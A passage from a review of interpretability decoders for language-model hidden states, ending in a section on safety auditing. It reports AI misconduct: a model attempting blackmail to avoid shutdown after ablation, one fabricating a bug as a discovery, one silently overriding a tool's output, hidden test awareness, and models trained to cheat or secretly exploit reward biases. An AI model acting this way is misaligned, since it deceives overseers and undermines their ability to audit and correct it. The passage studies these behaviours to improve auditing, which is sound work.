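The remainder's small effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, so even this effect depended on the word directions. The later layers had apparently used the remainder to reconstruct the concept in a form that the lens can read.

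This result partly follows from how the lens works. The lens selects directions by their effect on the words a model outputs, so those directions should matter most when the task is to output a word. The earlier swaps on two-step questions are a fairer test because they change an intermediate result that the model doesn't output. In that test, swapping the remainder still worked less than half as often as swapping the J-space component.

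Variance measures how much a state changes along a direction. How much that change affects the output depends on the later layers. Suppose a state has two numbers, x with a variance of 99 and y with a variance of 1, and the later layers ignore x and copy y to the output. The average Jacobian selects y, which explains 1% of the variance. If the variances were swapped, the Jacobian would still select y, but y would explain 99%. Ostrow and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to prove that a direction the J-lens selects can explain almost any share of the variance.

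Gurnee and colleagues found that in Sonnet 4.5, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. If an MLP made a component with 7% of the variance ten times as long and left the rest unchanged, the component's variance would grow 100-fold, because variance depends on the square of length. The component would then make up 700/(700 + 93), or about 88%, of the variance in the result. This is only an illustration, because a real MLP doesn't treat the two parts separately.

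The 90% figure is also a poor measure of how much useful information the lens misses. The unusually large coordinates found in many models can account for most of the variance even though they affect later layers only weakly. Better evidence comes from tasks that the model still performs correctly when its word directions are wrong or removed.

### Writing Spanish with "French" in the hidden state

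Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages, followed by different questions, without naming the passage's language in the text. They then swapped the J-lens direction for that language with the direction for another language. The table shows a Spanish passage with "Spanish" swapped for "French".

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
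| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed almost every answer that involved naming the language or inferring something from it. It had little effect on continuing the text or detecting a foreign sentence. Yet "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in every task. A readout can therefore be accurate without showing what the model is using for the task.

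The swap covered only the tokens of the question, not the passage. To continue the text, the model could still attend to the unedited Spanish words and possibly use J-lens directions at those positions. The experiment shows that fluent continuation does not depend on the word "Spanish" at the question. Applying the swap throughout the passage would test whether fluent continuation depends on that word anywhere.

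In the line-width experiment, the model read a passage with line breaks at a regular width and had to continue it in the same format. It broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length somehow. No numbers appeared in the readout, and an edit at every position that swapped each number in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break.

When asked how many characters a line of the same passage contained, the model answered "46". Numbers now appeared in the readout at twenty positions, and the swap changed the answer to "65". When asked only for the first letter of the number, the model answered "F" for "forty". Numbers appeared in the readout at even more positions, although the model never wrote one, and the swap changed the answer to "S" for "sixty". The pattern was similar across eleven passages.

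The failed swap during ordinary continuation is weak evidence on its own, because a swap has little to exchange if the number directions are barely active. The stronger evidence is that the model gets the width right without any number in the readout, but represents the width as a number when a question requires one. The line-break computation probably uses directions that the lens doesn't associate with number words.

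A narrow purpose could explain why this information has no word direction. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that a concept should have a shared direction if many parts of the network produce and use it. If only one part reads what another writes, the two can use a private format. The model may store line width this way during ordinary writing, since it needs the width for little except deciding where to break a line.

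### Removing the word directions

Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks while removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position, to see what the model can do without the content the lens reads. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

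| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Almost unchanged under heavy ablation |
| Finding the odd one out | Almost unchanged under heavy ablation |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | Almost unchanged under heavy ablation |
| Classifying sentiment | Almost unchanged under heavy ablation |
| Judging grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | Almost unchanged under heavy ablation |
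| Decoding a Caesar cipher | Fell well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Completing analogies | Fell well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Summarizing | Fell well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Fell well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Two-step questions | Fell well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Translating | Fell well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Writing sonnets | Fell well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Math problems answered directly (GSM8K) | Much less robust than with written steps |
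| The same problems with written steps | Much more robust than when answered directly |

Heavy ablation reduced Sonnet's accuracy on the two-step questions from near the maximum to almost zero. The ablation changed the next-word prediction much less often on ordinary text than on these questions. Haiku 4.5, the smaller model used for comparison, was not ablated.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can read, classify and extract text automatically, but needs the J-space to build an abstract understanding of a context and use it flexibly. The math results support part of this account. A model that writes down each step has less need to hold the intermediate results in its hidden states.

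The format of the answer could also explain some of the pattern. In most of the unaffected tasks, the model picks from a few options or copies words from the prompt, whereas most of the affected ones require it to produce something new. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, for example, but only MMLU lists the possible answers. Running the same trivia questions with and without answer options would help separate the effect of format from that of reasoning.

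The ablation also leaves some readable content, because it removes only ten of the roughly 25 vectors that are typically active. For tasks it can still do, the model may rely on the remaining vectors or on a second copy of the information elsewhere. The results show that the model can do these tasks without its most active word directions, but not that it does them entirely outside the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the readouts indirectly, by switching off the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that are best at copying J-lens directions between positions. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the original readouts stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after switching off random heads. Yet the model's top next-word prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% in the control. Much of the readout can therefore change without affecting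 the next word, although the missing content may matter later in the text.

### Features and properties without a word

Sparse autoencoders can describe some of the content the lens leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues passed each feature's direction through the J-lens and calculated the excess kurtosis of the resulting scores. A high value means the feature mostly corresponds to a few words.

A feature for numerical limits had a kurtosis of 20.9, in the top 0.1% of features, and its top words included "limit" in several forms and languages. It was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to output "limit". Most features scored much lower. One responded to the variable in a loop that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in a citation, and a third to section headings in academic papers. All three had a kurtosis of 0.5 or less, and their top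 words had nothing to do with what they seemed to detect.

At most about 15% of the features in any layer corresponded clearly to words, excluding features that mainly promote the next word. The figure depends on the autoencoder as well as the model, because a learned feature can combine several of the model's representations or split one of them. Still, the examples fit the line-width result, because a model has to track its position in a citation but rarely has to output words about that position.

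Probes can measure a property even when its name never appears in a readout. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for Python code and removed its J-space component, so that it responded only to content outside the word directions. They showed the model JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but the probe barely moved, although it did respond to real Python code.

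They found the same pattern for verb tense, part of speech and capitalization. Across the four properties, text that had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. The word direction evidently tracks what the model has been told to think about, while the probe responds to the properties of the text itself. Someone using only the lens could mistake the imagined language for the real one and miss the tense entirely.

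### Information that the answer leaves out

A hidden state can contain far more than its vocabulary projection shows. *What do your logits know?*, a study by Apple researchers, asked three models that accept images to say in one word whether a picture contained a particular object. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered almost every property of the picture nearly perfectly, including the colours and number of background objects that no question mentioned. The main exception was the position of the target object.

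The study then tested how much of this information remains after conversion to token scores. The final scores for "Yes" and "No" mainly contained information that affects the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. Probes recovered much more from the tuned lens's scores for the two words across all layers. Those scores still contained much of the information about the picture, even about properties the question did not mention.

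A ranked list can therefore hide information that its scores contain. Two pictures might both give "Yes" first and "No" second at every layer, so that a person reading the words would see no difference, while small differences in the scores reveal the colour of an object. The probes also recovered more about the picture when they used more of the final scores, but they recovered less about the background from these than from the same number of tuned lens scores.

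As with any probe, these results don't show that the colour of a background object affected the answer, and the Apple study acknowledges this limit. Keeping details that aren't needed for the current word is useful to a model because a later question might be about them.

### Counting letters without using the count

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which probes do much better than the model itself. They asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how many times a letter appears in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

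Linear probes at the last token of the word recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, even when the model then answered incorrectly. The probes also worked on words that were not in their training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information seems to be lost between the word and that position.

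Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right answer and that their last layers then suppress it. The probe results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each letter. Training therefore fixes which letter a probe counts, and the probe might learn to derive that count from general information about the word's spelling in the hidden state. The model would then have the information needed for the answer without having counted anything.

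The evidence for suppression comes mainly from the logit lens. At each layer, the researchers calculated

gap = probability of the model's answer − probability of the correct answer.

The gap between the probabilities of the two answers grew in the last layers, and in Qwen2.5-3B the final layer raised the probability of the usual answer, "1", by about 30%. But where the logit lens doesn't work, it may give both answers a probability near zero, which makes the gap small whatever the state contains. If the wrong answer then rises from 0 to 40% and the correct one from 0 to 10%, the gap grows by 30 percentage points even though the correct answer became more likely.

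Copying states between prompts gave some independent support for suppression. One attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B consistently made the correct answer less likely when the researchers inserted its output from a prompt that the model answered correctly. That shows the head suppresses the correct answer, but not that it overrides the count the probes found. A more direct test would change the hidden state along the probe's direction, for example from a count of 2 to a count of 3. If the later layers use that count, the model's output probabilities should shift towards "3", even if its final answer remains wrong.

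## Decoders that describe a hidden state in phrases or sentences

Vocabulary lenses can't name concepts that have no single token, so researchers have built decoders that return whole words, phrases or paragraphs. These descriptions can convey much more than a list of tokens, but it is harder to tell whether they come from the hidden state or from the decoder's guesses.

### A direction for each word

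In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the template lens, which finds a direction for any word on a prepared list, however many tokens the word takes. They used about 12,700 common words. For each one, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would appear and never use it. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the hidden states at the last position. They then compared this average with the averages for the other words and corrected for how much hidden states normally vary:

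t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average state before the word w, μ is the average over the other words, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. A word ranks high when the hidden state has a large component along its template t_w, and the method doesn't use the unembedding matrix.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. Before the word "blackmail", they average 5 and 1 above their usual values. Without the correction, the direction for "blackmail" is (5, 1). A typical blackmail state scores 26, but an unrelated state that is 10 above average on only the first number scores 50. Dividing by the variances changes the direction to (0.05, 1), so the blackmail state scores 1.25 and the unrelated one 0.5.

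Gurnee and colleagues tested the template lens and the J-lens on 126 multi-step questions with unspoken intermediates of one to four tokens. The J-lens did well on single tokens but much worse on longer words, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens did not help. For "photosynthesis", the J-lens could return "phot" at best. The template lens did about equally well at every length.

Swaps showed the same pattern. The model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Replacing the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer to "German", but making the same swap with the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not.

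The template lens has some of the tuned lens's problems, because it also learns which states come before which words. In early layers, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer. A few words also rank high on many unrelated texts, so Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the list. Even at the end of the network, the lens's top ten included the word the model was about to write only 67% of the time.

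### Phrases that must add up to the state

Nobody can list every phrase in advance, so Gurnee and colleagues also built the oracle lens, which proposes its own. It needs two extra models. The reconstructor learns to turn any phrase into the vector that the template method would give it, and the researchers then freeze it. The other model, the oracle, receives a hidden state and suggests a set of short phrases. The reconstructor turns these into vectors v_1 to v_K, and a fitting step chooses the weights that minimize

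‖h − (c_1 v_1 + … + c_K v_K)‖², with no weight below zero.

Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle for phrases that explain as much of the state h as possible. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance in h at new positions in Claude's replies, after whitening (the correction for variance and covariance that the template lens also uses).

A safety test shows what the longer outputs add. In the test, Claude works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut Claude down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

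| Decoder | Part of the output |
|---|---|
| J-lens | "black", "ext" |
| Template lens | "blackmail" |
| Oracle lens, phrases of 4 tokens | "expose his affair and", "personal leverage over him" |
| Oracle lens, phrases of 16 tokens | "The blackmail attempt focuses on the executive's personal life" |

The J-lens and template lens outputs come from the same layer and position. Someone reading the J-lens output would have to guess that "black" is the start of a longer word. The oracle lens output comes from Haiku 4.5, at the word "as" in an email's sign-off, so some of the extra detail could reflect a different hidden state rather than a better decoder.

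At most positions, the oracle lens returns likely continuations of the text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar places it often returns comments on the situation. At the timestamp of the email announcing the shutdown, it returned "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", while the model's own continuations were ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". Training does not treat these positions differently, so Gurnee and colleagues think the difference lies in the hidden states. The first-person wording is weaker evidence of what the hidden states contain, because the reconstructor learned from phrases in Claude's own replies.

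### Asking a model about an inserted state

A language model can also describe a hidden state directly. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes two early methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024. Both methods copy a hidden state into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and let a model continue the text. This requires no training if the same model produces and describes the state. Pal and colleagues did something similar in 2023, using an optimized prompt to predict later tokens.

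The results depend heavily on the prompt and on where the state is inserted. Patchscopes usually tries inserting the state at every layer of the describing model and counts an answer as correct if it appears in any of the outputs. In a 32-layer model, that allows 32 attempts at each question.

LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the describing model to answer questions about hidden states. In each training conversation, the assistant follows an instruction the researchers chose, such as "Talk like a pirate." The describing model receives hidden states from the conversation and a question like "What is the assistant's tone?" Since the instruction determines the correct answer, the researchers can check the model's answer without knowing how the hidden states represent that information.

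In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this to much more varied training data. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with small trained additions to its weights. Its prompt contains the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one hidden state v to the oracle's own state h at each placeholder:

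h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The formula gives every inserted state the same length as the oracle's own, so states from different layers need no separate adjustment.

The training set had about a million examples. Of these, 64,000 were LatentQA questions and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about properties such as sentiment and verb tense. In the other 600,000, the oracle had to predict the text just before or after the inserted states. This task needs no human labels and can use any text.

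Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to play Taboo, in which a model gives hints about a secret word without using it. The oracles identified the word in 21% of cases. The best earlier method that used the model's internals, which was based on the logit lens, identified it in 4%.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) got the largest improvement from better questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the hidden states there. These questions raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310 on a benchmark where guessing scores 0. Several other changes, including inserting the hidden states more strongly and taking them from five layers instead of one, brought the score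 to 0.435.

Yes-or-no results can mislead in either direction. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the state

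A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder that receives no question in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns a hidden state into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor has to recover the state from those paragraphs alone.

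The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean of h‖²)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average state, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The researchers first rescale every state to length 1. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the squared error between two such vectors is 2(1 − cosine similarity), so the reward depends only on direction.

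Training from scratch is unstable because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer state in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and guess what a language model would be representing internally at the end of each one. They first trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the hidden states and the reconstructor to recover the states from the guesses, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that helped the reconstructor recover the state, while continuing to train the reconstructor, and the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8. These values can't be compared directly with the oracle lens's 31%, which uses whitened states from a different set of positions.

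In another run of the blackmail test, with Claude Opus 4.6, an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A list of single tokens could hardly express that thought. The warm start is a reason for some caution, though, because the verbalizer learned its writing style from Claude's guesses about what models think.

The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two parts could have learned a private code. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so a code that depends on exact wording or order is unlikely.

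The verbalizer could also describe the state by quoting the text that produced it. Descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences, but at fewer than 500 tokens they are too short to repeat a full training text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues in its title that the descriptions identify a state rather than explain it. It also points out that the reconstructor computes its vector from a description, while the original state was computed from the text itself. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that both vectors came from the same reasoning.

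Editing a description provides more direct evidence. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that normally ends in "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones, reconstructed a hidden state from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's hidden state. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

That edit contained the new ending, so it may only have made the model more likely to say those words. In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't mention an odd number or tell the model to produce one. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using, at least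 in this artificial and rather fragile setting.

### Is it reading the state or the text?

A decoder given a hidden state from a sentence about Japan might correctly answer that the currency is the yen. The model under study may have retrieved that fact, but the decoder could also have detected "Japan" in the state and supplied the currency from its own training.

To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues reused questions from earlier tests of decoders, about facts such as currencies and athletes' sports. They compared the decoders with the same language model given the original text instead of its hidden states. The table shows average accuracy.

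| Model | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither decoder did better than answering from the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's hidden states at layer 15, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. This averaged 64% across the six categories, compared with 61% for the LatentQA decoder at the same layer. The LatentQA decoder could therefore have been recovering the text and answering from that, and these questions can't rule that out.

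A better test requires facts that the model under study knows and the decoder does not. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on biographies of invented people, then gave it prompts containing those people's names and tested a LatentQA decoder that had never seen the biographies. They made three versions of the biographies. In the first, the facts fit common associations with each name, so someone with a Spanish name might come from Spain. In the second, they shuffled the facts between people. The third used made-up names and made-up facts.

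| Version | Country | Favourite music | Favourite board game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts fit the names | 72% | 33% | 42% |
| Shuffled facts | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Made-up facts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The decoder looked successful only when it could guess from the name. When given states from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, it even did better on the original facts than on the shuffled ones.

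Li and colleagues then reversed the test, giving the decoder knowledge that the model under study lacked. An accurate decoder should have failed, but the LatentQA decoder got 12 to 45% of the answers right, depending on the question. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Either way, they can't have come from the model whose states the decoder was reading.

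The failures on invented people are less conclusive, because the facts may have been hard to find in the hidden states, in which case even an ideal decoder might do badly. In a related experiment, a probe trained directly on the hidden states reached only 18 to 38%.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with shuffled facts and got a more positive result. Their activation oracles named attributes of invented people about 14% of the time on open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. The prompt contained only a name, and the oracles had not been trained on states from a fine-tuned model, so recovering the prompt would not have helped. In the Taboo test, too, the prompt doesn't contain the secret word. Decoders can therefore find some information that exists only in the other model's weights, but they miss most of it, since the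 fine-tuned models themselves answered more than 80% of the open-ended questions correctly.

The newest evidence concerns information in the text that the model doesn't report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. The model saw either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight hidden states from random places in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

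This is a good argument against the claim that descriptions only repeat what the same model could get from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate still with only the text, so the text did contain the clues. The verbalizer may also have become better than the original Qwen at spotting them, because it had a lot of extra training in describing texts. Comparing it with a model trained for just as long to write descriptions from the text alone would help settle this.

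Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions reveal why a model got a question wrong. They gave 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked to Qwen, followed by one with a wrong option marked. They then removed the mark to check whether it had caused the wrong answer. A judge tried to tell this from the NLA description. After early training, neither more training nor a better NLA improved the judge's accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change the model's behaviour. One hidden state may not contain much information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

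### Invented details

A description that carries real information may still contain false claims, called confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims that could be compared with the text. Claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, the NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

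Two checks can help separate true claims from false ones. True claims more often reappear in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy for judging a single claim. Both checks were calibrated on facts about the text. It is unclear how well they work for the claims that matter most, such as "the model suspects a test", because nobody can look up whether those are true.

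Training can reduce the errors. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a language model judged to be true and a penalty for false ones. The descriptions became vague and hedged when they used this scoring throughout training. Using it only for the last 50 steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, although the NLA became worse at detecting concepts the researchers had inserted into the hidden state. The judge could check claims only against the text, so the training may have done little to improve the accuracy of claims about the model's reasoning.

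Bauer and colleagues recommend asking an activation oracle the same question several times. On the Taboo task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases, so keeping only those cases discarded more than half of the correct answers. Checking for agreement can't detect an error that the oracle makes every time, such as always answering that someone with a Spanish name is from Spain.

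Vague answers are another problem because they are hard to disprove. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the released Qwen3 oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. Wording also matters, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10 points either way.

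An oracle can also miss a concept that is present in a hidden state. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a hidden state contains a concept from whether an oracle can describe it.

### What the extra words cost

The decoders that can say the most are generally the most expensive and the least constrained by the hidden state.

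| Decoder | Preparation | Work for each state | What ties the words to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Backward passes on 10 to 1,000 prompts | One extra matrix multiplication | Average effect on the model's output |
| Template lens | A few hundred forward passes per word | One comparison per word | Average states before each word |
| Oracle lens | Templates, plus training two models | Generating and fitting about ten phrases | A weighted sum of vectors from a frozen reconstructor |
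| Activation oracle | About 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, 90 for 70 billion | Generating an answer | Training on questions with known answers |
| NLA | About 580 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model | Generating about 500 tokens | Reconstruction by a model trained alongside the verbalizer |

Gurnee and colleagues expect the oracle lens to confabulate less than an NLA, mainly because its reconstructor is frozen. An NLA's reconstructor can adapt to whatever the verbalizer writes, including false details that help reconstruction. The oracle lens can't adapt this way because its phrases have to reconstruct the state using fixed vectors. This explanation is plausible, but the published examples include no direct comparison of how often the two methods produce false claims.

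Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the states of neighbouring tokens so that one description could cover up to 256 of them. This works for information spread over a whole passage, but it works badly for the secret word in Taboo. The NLA finds that word mainly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging dilutes it with unrelated content. Reusing a trained NLA saves more computation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that an NLA still reconstructs states well after light fine-tuning of the model it was trained on.

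### Do they work in the early layers?

Most of these decoders work on states from the middle of the network or later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly trained their NLAs on states from two-thirds of the way through the network. Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles on states from 25%, 50% and 75% depth. When Bauer and colleagues compared layers, performance peaked at 62% depth, and states from five neighbouring layers worked better than those from any single layer.

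The best layer to decode depends on the information sought. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, then gave it states from other layers without retraining it. For six Taboo words, including "snow" and "ship", the NLA revealed the secret word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. When they inserted a concept at layer 12, the NLA named it more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24.

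They then built an NLA that receives the states from layers 8 to 35 all at once. It found the early Taboo words and inserted concepts more often, and did about as well as the original or better on the other tests. But it was still trained to reconstruct only layer 24, so training does little to reward descriptions of early content that has disappeared by then. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) feeds states from every layer of Qwen3.6-27B into the matching layers of an activation oracle. This oracle has access to the early layers, but a correct answer doesn't show which layer the information came from.

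Good performance on early layers can be misleading because early states still closely resemble the input tokens. Li and colleagues' LatentQA decoder averaged 64% over Llama's layers 1 to 15, slightly better than the 61% it got from layer 15 alone. Llama also got 64% from the text, so the decoder was probably just recognizing the words in the prompt.

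## What unreadable layers cost safety auditing

Safety auditors try to find out whether a model would misbehave in ways that ordinary testing does not reveal. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors search it for signs of deception or cheating. But that text can omit what drives the behaviour, so auditors also want to read the hidden states. Vocabulary lenses have revealed several things missing from the text. When these lenses fail, it matters more in auditing than in most research, because an auditor usually doesn't know which word to look for.

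### Reasons that the text leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that returned 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that it had replaced the tool's answer. Someone who read only its reply would have had no reason to suspect a faulty tool.

A model can also recognize a safety test without mentioning it. Recognizing a test may lead a model to behave better than it would in ordinary use, so auditors count how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested. That count can fall even as recognition rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested unprompted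 only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

### The blackmail test

The blackmail test shows how a lens can help. In the test, Claude learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports J-lens readouts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read the emails, before it wrote anything. "Leverage" and "black" appeared at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the announcement of the shutdown. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, so the model seemed to recognize that the scenario was invented.

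Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour by removing the J-lens directions for 28 related tokens, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", at every position in the layers where the lens works. They ran each of six versions of the test 30 times.

| | Unedited model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
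| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

In most of the edited runs, the model still refused, arguing that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Recognizing the test was therefore only one reason for its good behaviour, but it seemed to hide a tendency to blackmail that never appeared in the unedited runs.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* offers a simpler explanation for part of this result. Removing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake", and what it writes affects what it does next. Banning such words from the output might therefore have a similar effect. According to the review, some of the effect is probably still real, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

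About 52 of the unedited runs fit that description. If the model attempted blackmail in 7% of such runs, as it did after the edit, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 would be about 2%. This calculation treats the runs as independent, although they come from only six prompts. Banning the words without editing the hidden state would test the simpler explanation directly.

Readouts can also suggest explanations that an auditor might not think of. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress. The readout at the search results contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took them for a prompt injection. Neel Nanda, who wrote the review, would not have thought of this explanation on first reading.

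Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to check Opus 4.6 before its release. In one transcript, the model failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. In a long transcript, such words could show an auditor where to start reading.

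### Two models with implanted aims

In real audits, nobody knows for certain what a model is hiding, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-lens on two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to have bad aims.

The first model, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more broadly. Gurnee and colleagues counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the top ten at the start of replies to 40 ordinary coding prompts. A baseline model showed almost none. The misaligned model showed them even when asked to write a checker for credit card numbers, a task with no test to cheat on.

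But the words may not represent an intention to deceive. The model was trained first on documents that described ways of cheating, and then on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. The words were already common after the document training alone, so they could partly reflect the content of those documents. Still, both the words and the misbehaviour became more common after the coding training and less common after safety training, so the words did follow the behaviour to some extent.

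Marks and colleagues had trained the second model to believe that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and keep this aim secret. At the start of its replies, even to unrelated questions, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words. The J-lens never showed either word in a baseline model, and the logit lens showed neither in the misaligned one.

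This is good evidence that the J-lens can reveal something the logit lens misses. But Gurnee and colleagues knew the aim in advance, so they knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know the aim would have seen those words in a list made up mostly of words like "assistant", "chat" and "bot". The review also warns that training of this kind can make a model represent its training topic all the time. An aim that develops during ordinary training might leave a weaker trace.

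### Detecting unspoken test awareness

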